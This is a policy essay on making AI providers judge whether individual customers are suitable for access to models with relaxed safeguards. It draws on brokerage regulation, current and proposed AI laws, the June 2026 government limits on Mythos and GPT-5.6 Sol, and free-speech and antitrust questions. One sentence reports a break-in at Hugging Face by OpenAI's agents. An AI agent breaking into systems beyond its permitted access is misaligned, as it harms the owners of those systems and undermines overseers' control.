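In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. *An update on independent evaluators*, which announced the arrangement, compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. This is a clear improvement on METR's earlier review of the risk report, which Anthropic could have blocked.

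OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Evaluators who examine an AI company by agreement have less power than bank examiners. A bank examiner works for a government agency, has a legal right to see the books and can start proceedings that end in a fine, and the bank can't refuse to be examined. Evaluators can embarrass a company but can't order it to do anything, and they know that a harsh report may make the company less willing to renew the agreement.

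Their expertise is also in what models can do and how they behave, which suits the reasonable-basis part of the duty. Checking whether a testing firm's client reference is genuine is a job for somebody more like a fraud investigator, so a regulator would need both kinds of people.

Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors who are more independent but see less. A regulator could use both by placing its own examiners inside the largest providers and having outside auditors re-examine samples of approvals.

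### Individuals who can lose their jobs

A fine on a large company may not hurt the people who decided to break the rules. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 applications and saves $1,500 on each, or $15 million in total, by skipping careful reviews. If a regulator would discover this one time in five, the fine would have to exceed $75 million to make skipping the reviews unprofitable on average. A regulator may hesitate to impose a fine that large, but it could more easily bar the executive who gave the order.

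Chinmayi Sharma, writing in the *Washington University Law Review*, would put the responsibility on engineers. They would need a licence to build commercial AI products, and would have to complete training, prove their competence and follow the profession's own technical and ethical standards. Professional tribunals would hear malpractice complaints from colleagues or the public. Sharma argues that many engineers want to build safer systems and that a licence would give them grounds to refuse if an employer told them to cut corners.

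Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, doubts that AI engineers are ready for a professional standard of care, because the field is young and hasn't agreed on good practice. Sharma replies that this is the reason to create a profession, which would force engineers to agree. That may be right in the long run, but a tribunal can't fairly punish an engineer for breaking a standard that doesn't exist yet.

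For a suitability duty, it generally makes more sense to license reviewers and the executives who supervise them than to license engineers. Engineers can answer for the tests of the model, but a reviewer decides whether the security firm gets Red Team Access. The reviewer's role is therefore closer to the broker's, and the supervising executive's is closer to the principal's. There are also far fewer reviewers and executives than engineers, and their duties are easier to write down: they should read the evidence, check it with its source and record their reasons.

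Egan, Matvos and Seru's results suggest that a bad record alone won't keep people out of the brokerage industry, so the regulator has to be able to bar them. But a bar covers only work that needs a licence. People who leave FINRA's jurisdiction may carry on in parts of finance that don't require its registration. Similarly, a barred reviewer might move to a cloud platform that resells the same models, unless the register covers resellers too.

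The regulator should judge reviewers as it judges brokers, on what they could have known at the time. Otherwise, reviewers may refuse every unusual applicant to protect their careers. The regulator should fault a reviewer who never opened an attachment, but not one who was deceived by a good forgery.

Regulators also learn a great deal from insiders. The SEC received about 26,000 tips in the 2026 fiscal year and paid 65 people more than $158 million in rewards, according to Randall. An employee who saw an executive overrule the reviewers could report it years before an examiner happened to select that file.

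### Compensating people who never signed a contract

The retiree can take her broker to arbitration because she is his customer. If the extortionist uses a model to shut down a hospital, neither the hospital nor its patients have an agreement with the provider that would let them do the same. They may not know that he used a model, or which provider supplied it.

When a victim or the police report a serious attack, the provider should have to search its records and tell the regulator what it finds. It makes sense to let the regulator decide whether the provider had a reasonable basis for approving the attacker and, if it didn't, order compensation, as FINRA orders restitution. The alternative is to leave each victim to sue without seeing the attacker's application, which the provider will call confidential but the regulator can see.

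Giving up the profits would not be enough. In the earlier example of the large security company, the provider stood to make $200,000 from a customer whose misuse would cost outsiders $500 million. A large developer might survive a claim of that size, but a small reseller would go bankrupt, much like the small brokerages that leave awards unpaid. Resellers should therefore carry insurance before they offer dangerous capabilities, and the developer that chose them could be liable for whatever the insurance doesn't cover. That liability would also give developers a reason to choose resellers carefully.

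### An industry body or a public agency

FINRA is a private organisation funded by its members, and it makes a reasonable case for this arrangement. FINRA costs taxpayers nothing, can draw on the expertise of people in the industry, and examines thousands of small firms that the SEC would struggle to reach. An AI equivalent could pay engineers more than most governments do and revise its rules each time the models change.

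An industry that regulates itself may be too lenient. In 1996 the SEC found that the NASD, FINRA's predecessor, had failed to oversee the Nasdaq market properly and had let dealers there influence its regulatory work. The NASD had to give independent members a larger role in running it. In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC for permission to give industry representatives a majority over public ones on its board, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). FINRA responds that it no longer owns Nasdaq, that its professional staff decide on enforcement and that the SEC still oversees it.

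FINRA's finances can look awkward too, because its members are the firms it regulates. In 2025 it ordered firms to pay customers $17.1 million and gave its member firms $150 million in fee rebates. The rebates were not improper, since FINRA aims to break even and had a good year on its investments.

A public agency doesn't answer to the companies it regulates. It can have legal powers over people who don't belong to an industry body, receive secret intelligence about an applicant and work with the police. But its enforcement can shrink quickly when the politicians who oversee it change, as the SEC's has since 2024. It may also struggle to recruit people who understand the models.

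The choice between self-regulation and a public agency depends mostly on the number of firms. Self-regulation works tolerably in brokerage partly because no single firm dominates 3,200 others. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a body they ran would consist of direct competitors judging one another's customers. They might agree to go easy on each other, or use the rules to keep out newcomers. A public agency should therefore examine the developers, funded by a levy to protect its budget from a hostile government. The case for an industry body is stronger for the thousands of software companies and resellers that build on the models, provided the agency can overrule it and examine its members directly.

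## Writing the duty into law

A regulator can examine providers only if a law gives those providers a duty to meet. No AI law in the United States or the EU yet requires a provider to judge whether an individual customer should have access to a model. But governments could probably impose such a duty, because older laws make sellers of other risky products check who is buying and why.

### What AI laws require about customers

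The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those that pose systemic risk. Providers must test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the provider. The accompanying code of practice mentions limiting access to vetted users as one of several options, so a provider can comply without vetting anyone.

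California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it noted that developers would face monetary penalties for breaking their published commitments. If a developer promises in its framework to vet every customer who wants weaker safeguards, California can therefore enforce that promise. But the law also gives developers a reason to promise less, because those that don't promise to vet customers have no duty to do so.

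SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but it defines these narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. Goyal and colleagues point out that even the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents didn't qualify. If an approved customer used a model to steal a clinic's records, the developer would probably not have to report it.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could report that a company had ignored its own vetting policy, but neither law requires a company to have one.

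The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A provider that advertised careful vetting and then approved everyone would be deceiving people. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court applied this test to a website that created and sent cheques for its users without confirming that they controlled the bank accounts. Fraudsters used the site to draw on strangers' accounts, and the court held the company liable although other people had committed the fraud.

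The FTC could make the same argument against a provider that relaxed its safeguards for the extortionist without checking his story. But it would have to prove harm, or likely harm, case by case, and it usually can't fine a company for a first unfair practice.

### Laws that already make sellers judge buyers

The closest American precedent is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires companies that sell credit reports to make a reasonable effort to verify each new buyer's identity and stated purpose before supplying a report. The Act protects the people the reports describe, who are not the seller's customers, just as a hospital attacked by someone using an AI model is not the AI provider's customer.

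ChoicePoint, a data broker, did these checks badly. Criminals posing as small businesses obtained the records of more than 163,000 people. Some used public fax machines to send several applications for supposedly separate companies, and ChoicePoint approved them anyway. In 2006 it agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and $5 million to compensate consumers.

Export law also requires sellers to consider the buyer's purpose. An American company may not export even an ordinary product if it has reason to know that the buyer will use it to make chemical or biological weapons. In its guidance, the Commerce Department lists warning signs, such as a customer who won't say what the product is for, and tells exporters not to "self-blind" by avoiding information. Brokers once used the words "if any" in the NASD's rule as an excuse to avoid information about their customers.

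Export law is harder to apply to a model that stays on the provider's computers. The Commerce Department had generally not treated remote use of software as an export, but in June 2026 it used an export order against two of Anthropic's models.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives released a 269-page draft AI law that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it was harmful on balance because it would override state laws.

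In July the same group introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It was referred to two committees that day, the latest step recorded in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it by the end of the current term on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Under the bill, developers would have to publish each new model's intended use and the restrictions that apply to customers in general. Similar requirements in the June draft largely matched the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A developer would have to describe how it chooses which customers get weaker safeguards only if that process was part of its safety framework.

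The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess, at least every six months, whether they were controlling catastrophic risk acceptably. The bill's test is whether the expected benefits of the model as a whole outweigh that risk, which resembles reasonable-basis suitability. A model could pass because thousands of honest testers benefit from it, even if the developer had also approved the extortionist. An assessor might still criticise careless vetting if the developer relied on vetting to keep the risk down.

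Of the bill's provisions, the emergency powers come closest to dealing with individual customers. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict its use by particular people, for particular purposes or through particular channels. A first order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days and would get a decision within 30 days of asking. Later orders would last 90 days and could be renewed. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million a day for each violation, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

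These powers would rarely apply to ordinary criminals. A risk is catastrophic under the bill only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. An extortionist who shut down one hospital might well meet neither threshold. The Secretary would also decide whom to cut off in an emergency, while the provider would have no general duty to assess customers beforehand.

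States might be able to fill the gap. The bill would stop them from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. A state law requiring providers to vet buyers of hacking tools wouldn't obviously fall into any of these. But if the state also demanded the approval files, a developer could object that the law forced it to disclose how it manages catastrophic risk. Without the files, the state would struggle to enforce the duty.

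### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would also require outside evaluation of models for catastrophic risk, but evaluators could certify themselves, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The threshold for blocking, over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, was similar to the FRONTIER Act's (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026).

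None of the provisions that Hashim describes would require a provider to assess individual customers. The bill would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of leaving it available. Anthropic has said it will revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

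In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino also said that the draft put ideas from an earlier Anthropic framework into legislative language and didn't include everything the company wanted. In that framework, from June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that anyone given privileged access to a model, such as access with reduced safeguards, should have to protect that access in proportion to the harm a breach could do. Such a rule would legally require the security controls that Anthropic now asks its customers to attest to. But it would apply to the customer and wouldn't require the provider to decide whether the customer should have access.

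### How the government chose the customers in June 2026

While Congress was considering these general rules, the Trump administration was already deciding who could use particular models. Officials had begun to worry about hacking after Anthropic warned earlier in the year that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary. Officials took much stronger action while they were still working out the details.

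On 12 June, days after Anthropic unveiled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered the company to block foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, probably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign. The administration feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern would misuse such models, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

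Security experts objected that the order mostly hurt defenders, as iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* also reports. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said almost nobody in his field saw any factual basis for the order. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. Officials may have had intelligence he hadn't seen, but that would hardly explain their next action.

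On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that the administration had approved these customers. The South China Morning Post describes them more mildly, as a small group of vetted partners whose details the authorities received. OpenAI accepted the arrangement for a few weeks but said "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default.

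Hours later, Anthropic said that the government had let it restore Mythos 5 to a limited group, which included more than 100 organisations. Fable 5 stayed offline, although Anthropic had presented it as the safer version of Mythos. This may have been because Fable was meant for the general public, whom nobody had vetted. Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the House bill, complained that officials were deciding company by company who got access, with no law, process or oversight.

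### Approval by officials and judgment by providers

Under the June arrangement, OpenAI needed the government's permission for each customer but didn't have to make a reasoned judgment of its own. A duty modelled on the broker's would require the provider to gather evidence, decide whether to grant access and record its reasons. A regulator would later check samples of those decisions. Officials can approve 20 customers, or perhaps 100, but they would struggle with the thousands of applications that a provider might get for a defensive tier.

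The June order also sorted people by nationality. It would have barred a Canadian hospital's security team along with a Russian intelligence officer, but allowed an extortionist with an American passport to keep using the models. If Anthropic had known more about its users, it might at least have been able to keep the models available to Americans. The government has less drastic options in an emergency when providers keep good customer profiles.

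Official approval also leaves refused customers with nobody to hold to account. The administration published no standard that a hospital could show it met, and a provider that only passes on the government's decision can't explain it. Official approval also creates a risk of favouritism. Anthropic was suing the government at the time, after the Pentagon designated it a national security risk, so its customers could reasonably wonder whether that dispute affected their access.

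The law could still use what officials know, for example that a security firm is a front for a foreign intelligence service. It could give them a fixed period, say two weeks, to object to an applicant for the most dangerous tier, and require them to defend any objection before a judge who can see secret evidence. If they missed the deadline, the provider would decide alone.

The FRONTIER Act would restrain the government in a different way, by making the Act's emergency orders the executive's only means of restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might have prevented the order of 12 June. But officials could still have relied on export law by arguing that they were worried about foreign spies rather than a catastrophe.

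### Free speech and the newsletter publisher

A language model produces text, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects publishing and reading text. Providers or customers could therefore argue that a compulsory suitability assessment in effect requires customers to have a licence to read.

The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an investment adviser after several convictions, including one for misappropriating a client's money. He kept publishing investment newsletters for thousands of subscribers, and the SEC sued to stop him. The Court ruled for Lowe. The majority avoided the First Amendment question by holding that the Investment Advisers Act exempts genuine publishers whose advice is impersonal, meaning not tailored to any client's portfolio.

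Three justices would have decided the case on First Amendment grounds. Justice White wrote for them that the government may license professionals who take a client's affairs "personally in hand" and exercise judgment for that client, but not people who merely offer opinions to the public.

By this reasoning, the government could regulate a sales team that studied the clinic's work and recommended an agent for it, but not a general brochure on AI in healthcare. FINRA's test for a recommendation makes much the same distinction. White's opinion was not the Court's, though. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection, but it still allowed rules on professional conduct that affect speech only incidentally.

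*Lowe* helps the government less when an applicant wants a model with relaxed safeguards, because he is asking for the model itself, not advice about it. The government would do better to argue that it is regulating what the model does. An agent that breaks into a network is acting, and working attack code is a tool. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

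This argument is weaker when the danger comes from an explanation, as it may in biology. Nobody needs permission to read a textbook that explains how a virus spreads. But in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, so a narrow restriction with a strong security reason might survive a legal challenge. The duty would be more likely to survive if legislators limited it to capabilities that tests had shown to be dangerous and exempted ordinary questions.

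### Vague standards and unequal treatment

A provider could also argue that "a reasonable basis" is too vague for it to know what the law forbids. But American courts are fairly tolerant of general standards in business regulation. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a local law that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs", although shops had to work out which pipes and clips it covered. The Court reasoned that businesses can study the law or ask officials what it means, and that laws with civil penalties can be less precise than those with criminal ones.

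Brokers work under a similarly general standard, but they have decades of decisions to guide them. An AI regulator would have none at first, so it should publish worked examples and answer providers' questions in advance. Criminal penalties make sense only for disobeying a specific order, as in the FRONTIER Act, because then the company knows exactly what it must do.

Discrimination is a more practical worry. Anyone judging thousands of strangers may use nationality as an easy substitute for evidence. A provider that chose to exclude foreigners, without an order like the one in June, could break the law. California's Unruh Act, for example, forbids businesses to discriminate by national origin, citizenship or immigration status. Legislators should state that nationality alone is not a reason for refusal unless sanctions or export law requires it.

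Neutral requirements that keep out some groups more than others are harder to deal with. A demand for a recognised accreditation, or for a passport from a listed country, applies to everyone but favours applicants from rich countries. Both the Unruh Act and the federal law on racial discrimination in contracts generally require proof of intent to discriminate, so an honest tester from a poor country would probably lose a lawsuit. A suitability law would have to protect such applicants itself, for example by requiring providers to accept other evidence of equal strength.

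### Sharing lists of refused customers

A provider's refusal achieves little if the extortionist can apply to a rival provider the next day. But competitors who agree not to deal with someone risk breaking antitrust law. Two old Supreme Court cases illustrate this risk.

In *Eastern States Retail Lumber Dealers' Association v. United States* (1914), retailers circulated a list of wholesalers who had sold directly to consumers. The list was meant to get other retailers to stop buying from these wholesalers, and the Court held it illegal. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the manufacturers exchanged information about builders who used contracts for particular jobs to order more cement than those jobs needed. The Court allowed this because sellers may share facts that help them avoid fraud, and the manufacturers had not agreed on how to act on the information.

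AI providers could therefore probably tell one another that an applicant had submitted a forged certificate, as long as each made its own decision about the applicant. If they shared a list of "unsuitable" customers without giving reasons, it would look much more like the retailers' list. It could also hide an attempt to keep out a competitor.

Providers should also treat the people on a list fairly. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court held that the Exchange had violated antitrust law because it had given him no notice or hearing. Providers should tell an applicant what they have shared about him and correct anything he proves wrong.

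Congress could remove much of the remaining doubt. The USA PATRIOT Act already lets banks share information about suspected money laundering and terrorist financing, and protects them from being sued for it if they follow its rules. A similar provision for AI could cover confirmed fraud and misuse, and explicitly exempt the exchange of facts, but not joint refusals, from antitrust law.

### Customers who go elsewhere

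A refused customer may turn to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, or to a foreign provider with no duty to ask questions. Part of Stamos's complaint about the June order was that if a Chinese model poses the same risks as Fable, blocking Fable stops few attackers and deprives defenders of a good tool.

This objection is strong when the restricted abilities are already widely available, but weaker when the restricted model is ahead of downloadable ones. Suppose downloadable models take six months to match its skill at finding flaws. If defenders get approval in two weeks, they have about five and a half months to repair their systems before any criminal can use an equally good model. If approval takes five months, they have only one month. The value of the restriction depends heavily on how quickly the provider approves honest applicants.

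Once a downloadable model has the same capability, the duty mostly delays honest customers, and the regulator should lift it for that capability. The regulator should test the downloadable model itself before deciding, because a provider that wants fewer checks will readily claim that a rival's model is just as dangerous. The FRONTIER Act leaves open whether the availability of another model matters. It disregards the risk from information that people can already get from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer couldn't use another AI model as an excuse. Yet for help with weapons it counts only assistance "that is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that a downloadable model makes the assistance public.

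Legislators can apply the duty to foreign companies that sell to customers in their country, and to cloud companies that run downloadable models for others. They can't make the publisher of a model's parameters judge each person who downloads them. In the United States, that publisher would also have the best free speech defence, because it deals with the public at large, as Lowe did with his newsletter. So nobody would have to assess an extortionist who downloaded a model and ran it on his own machines, though the largest models need so much hardware that he might have to rent it.

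Honest customers may leave as well. A tester in Lisbon who lost access to Mythos 5 in June could have rebuilt her tools around a Chinese model and never come back. The provider would lose her fees, and nobody with a duty to prevent misuse would see what she did. The more customers a law burdens, the more have a reason to leave, so this objection is strongest against a broad duty.

### Four ways to write the duty

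Legislators could require anything from a published document to a full judgment about every customer:

| Design | Burden | Whom it reaches | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | Low, because one set of documents serves everyone | Buyers who read and understand the documents | Easy to check publication, harder to check accuracy |
| Warning after a failed appropriateness test | Moderate, with a short test for each customer | Buyers who don't understand the product | Easy to check that the provider gave the warning, hard to tell whether it helped |
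| Mandatory gate for the most dangerous capabilities | High for each applicant, nothing for anyone else | Applicants who might harm other people | Possible with access to files, random samples and test applicants |
| General best-interest duty | High for almost every sale | Buyers who rely on the provider's judgment | Difficult, because the relevant facts change with every use |

Suppose a provider has a million business customers, of whom 10,000 want a dangerous capability. Carefully reviewing only those 10,000, at $1,500 each, would cost $15 million. Giving every customer the same review would cost $1.5 billion, and even a superficial $100 review of each would cost $100 million. An appropriateness test that took each customer five minutes would take about 83,000 hours of customers' time in total, or roughly 40 years of full-time work.

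Disclosure would help the clinic only if the documents mentioned the agent's trouble with Portuguese and somebody at the clinic read them. A warning might make the clinic reconsider if the test had covered its patients' languages. The gate wouldn't help, since sorting messages isn't a dangerous capability. Under a best-interest duty, the sales team couldn't have recommended the agent without finding out who the patients were.

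The extortionist would ignore a document or a warning, and a best-interest duty would, if anything, help him get what he wanted. Of the four designs, only the gate requires the provider to refuse him. The gate is also the easiest of the stricter designs to defend in court, because it covers few people and has a clear security purpose. It also gives ordinary customers no reason to leave.

The gate would therefore be the best place to start, alongside the disclosure that state laws already require. Legislators could deal with the clinic separately by applying brokers' best-interest duty only when the provider recommends the product for one of a short list of uses, such as sorting patients or assessing credit. A duty covering every sale would burden the marketing firm that wants slogans as much as it would burden the clinic.

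A law that created the gate would need to:

- define the capabilities it covers by what models achieve in tests, and let the regulator add or remove capabilities as models change;
- forbid a provider to grant access without a reasonable basis and written reasons;
- set deadlines for decisions and give refused applicants an independent appeal;
- let providers share confirmed fraud and misuse, but not agree on whom to refuse;
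- give the regulator the approval files and say whether states may go further.

The law should also spare a provider any penalty if it did everything properly and was still deceived, since brokers don't guarantee results either. But full immunity from lawsuits would be a mistake. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed evaluators nearly as much protection over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, with an exception only for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. If providers had the same protection, a hospital that was attacked could recover nothing from a provider that had carelessly approved the attacker. In its framework, Anthropic takes the better view that complying with federal rules should not by itself protect a developer from liability under state law.
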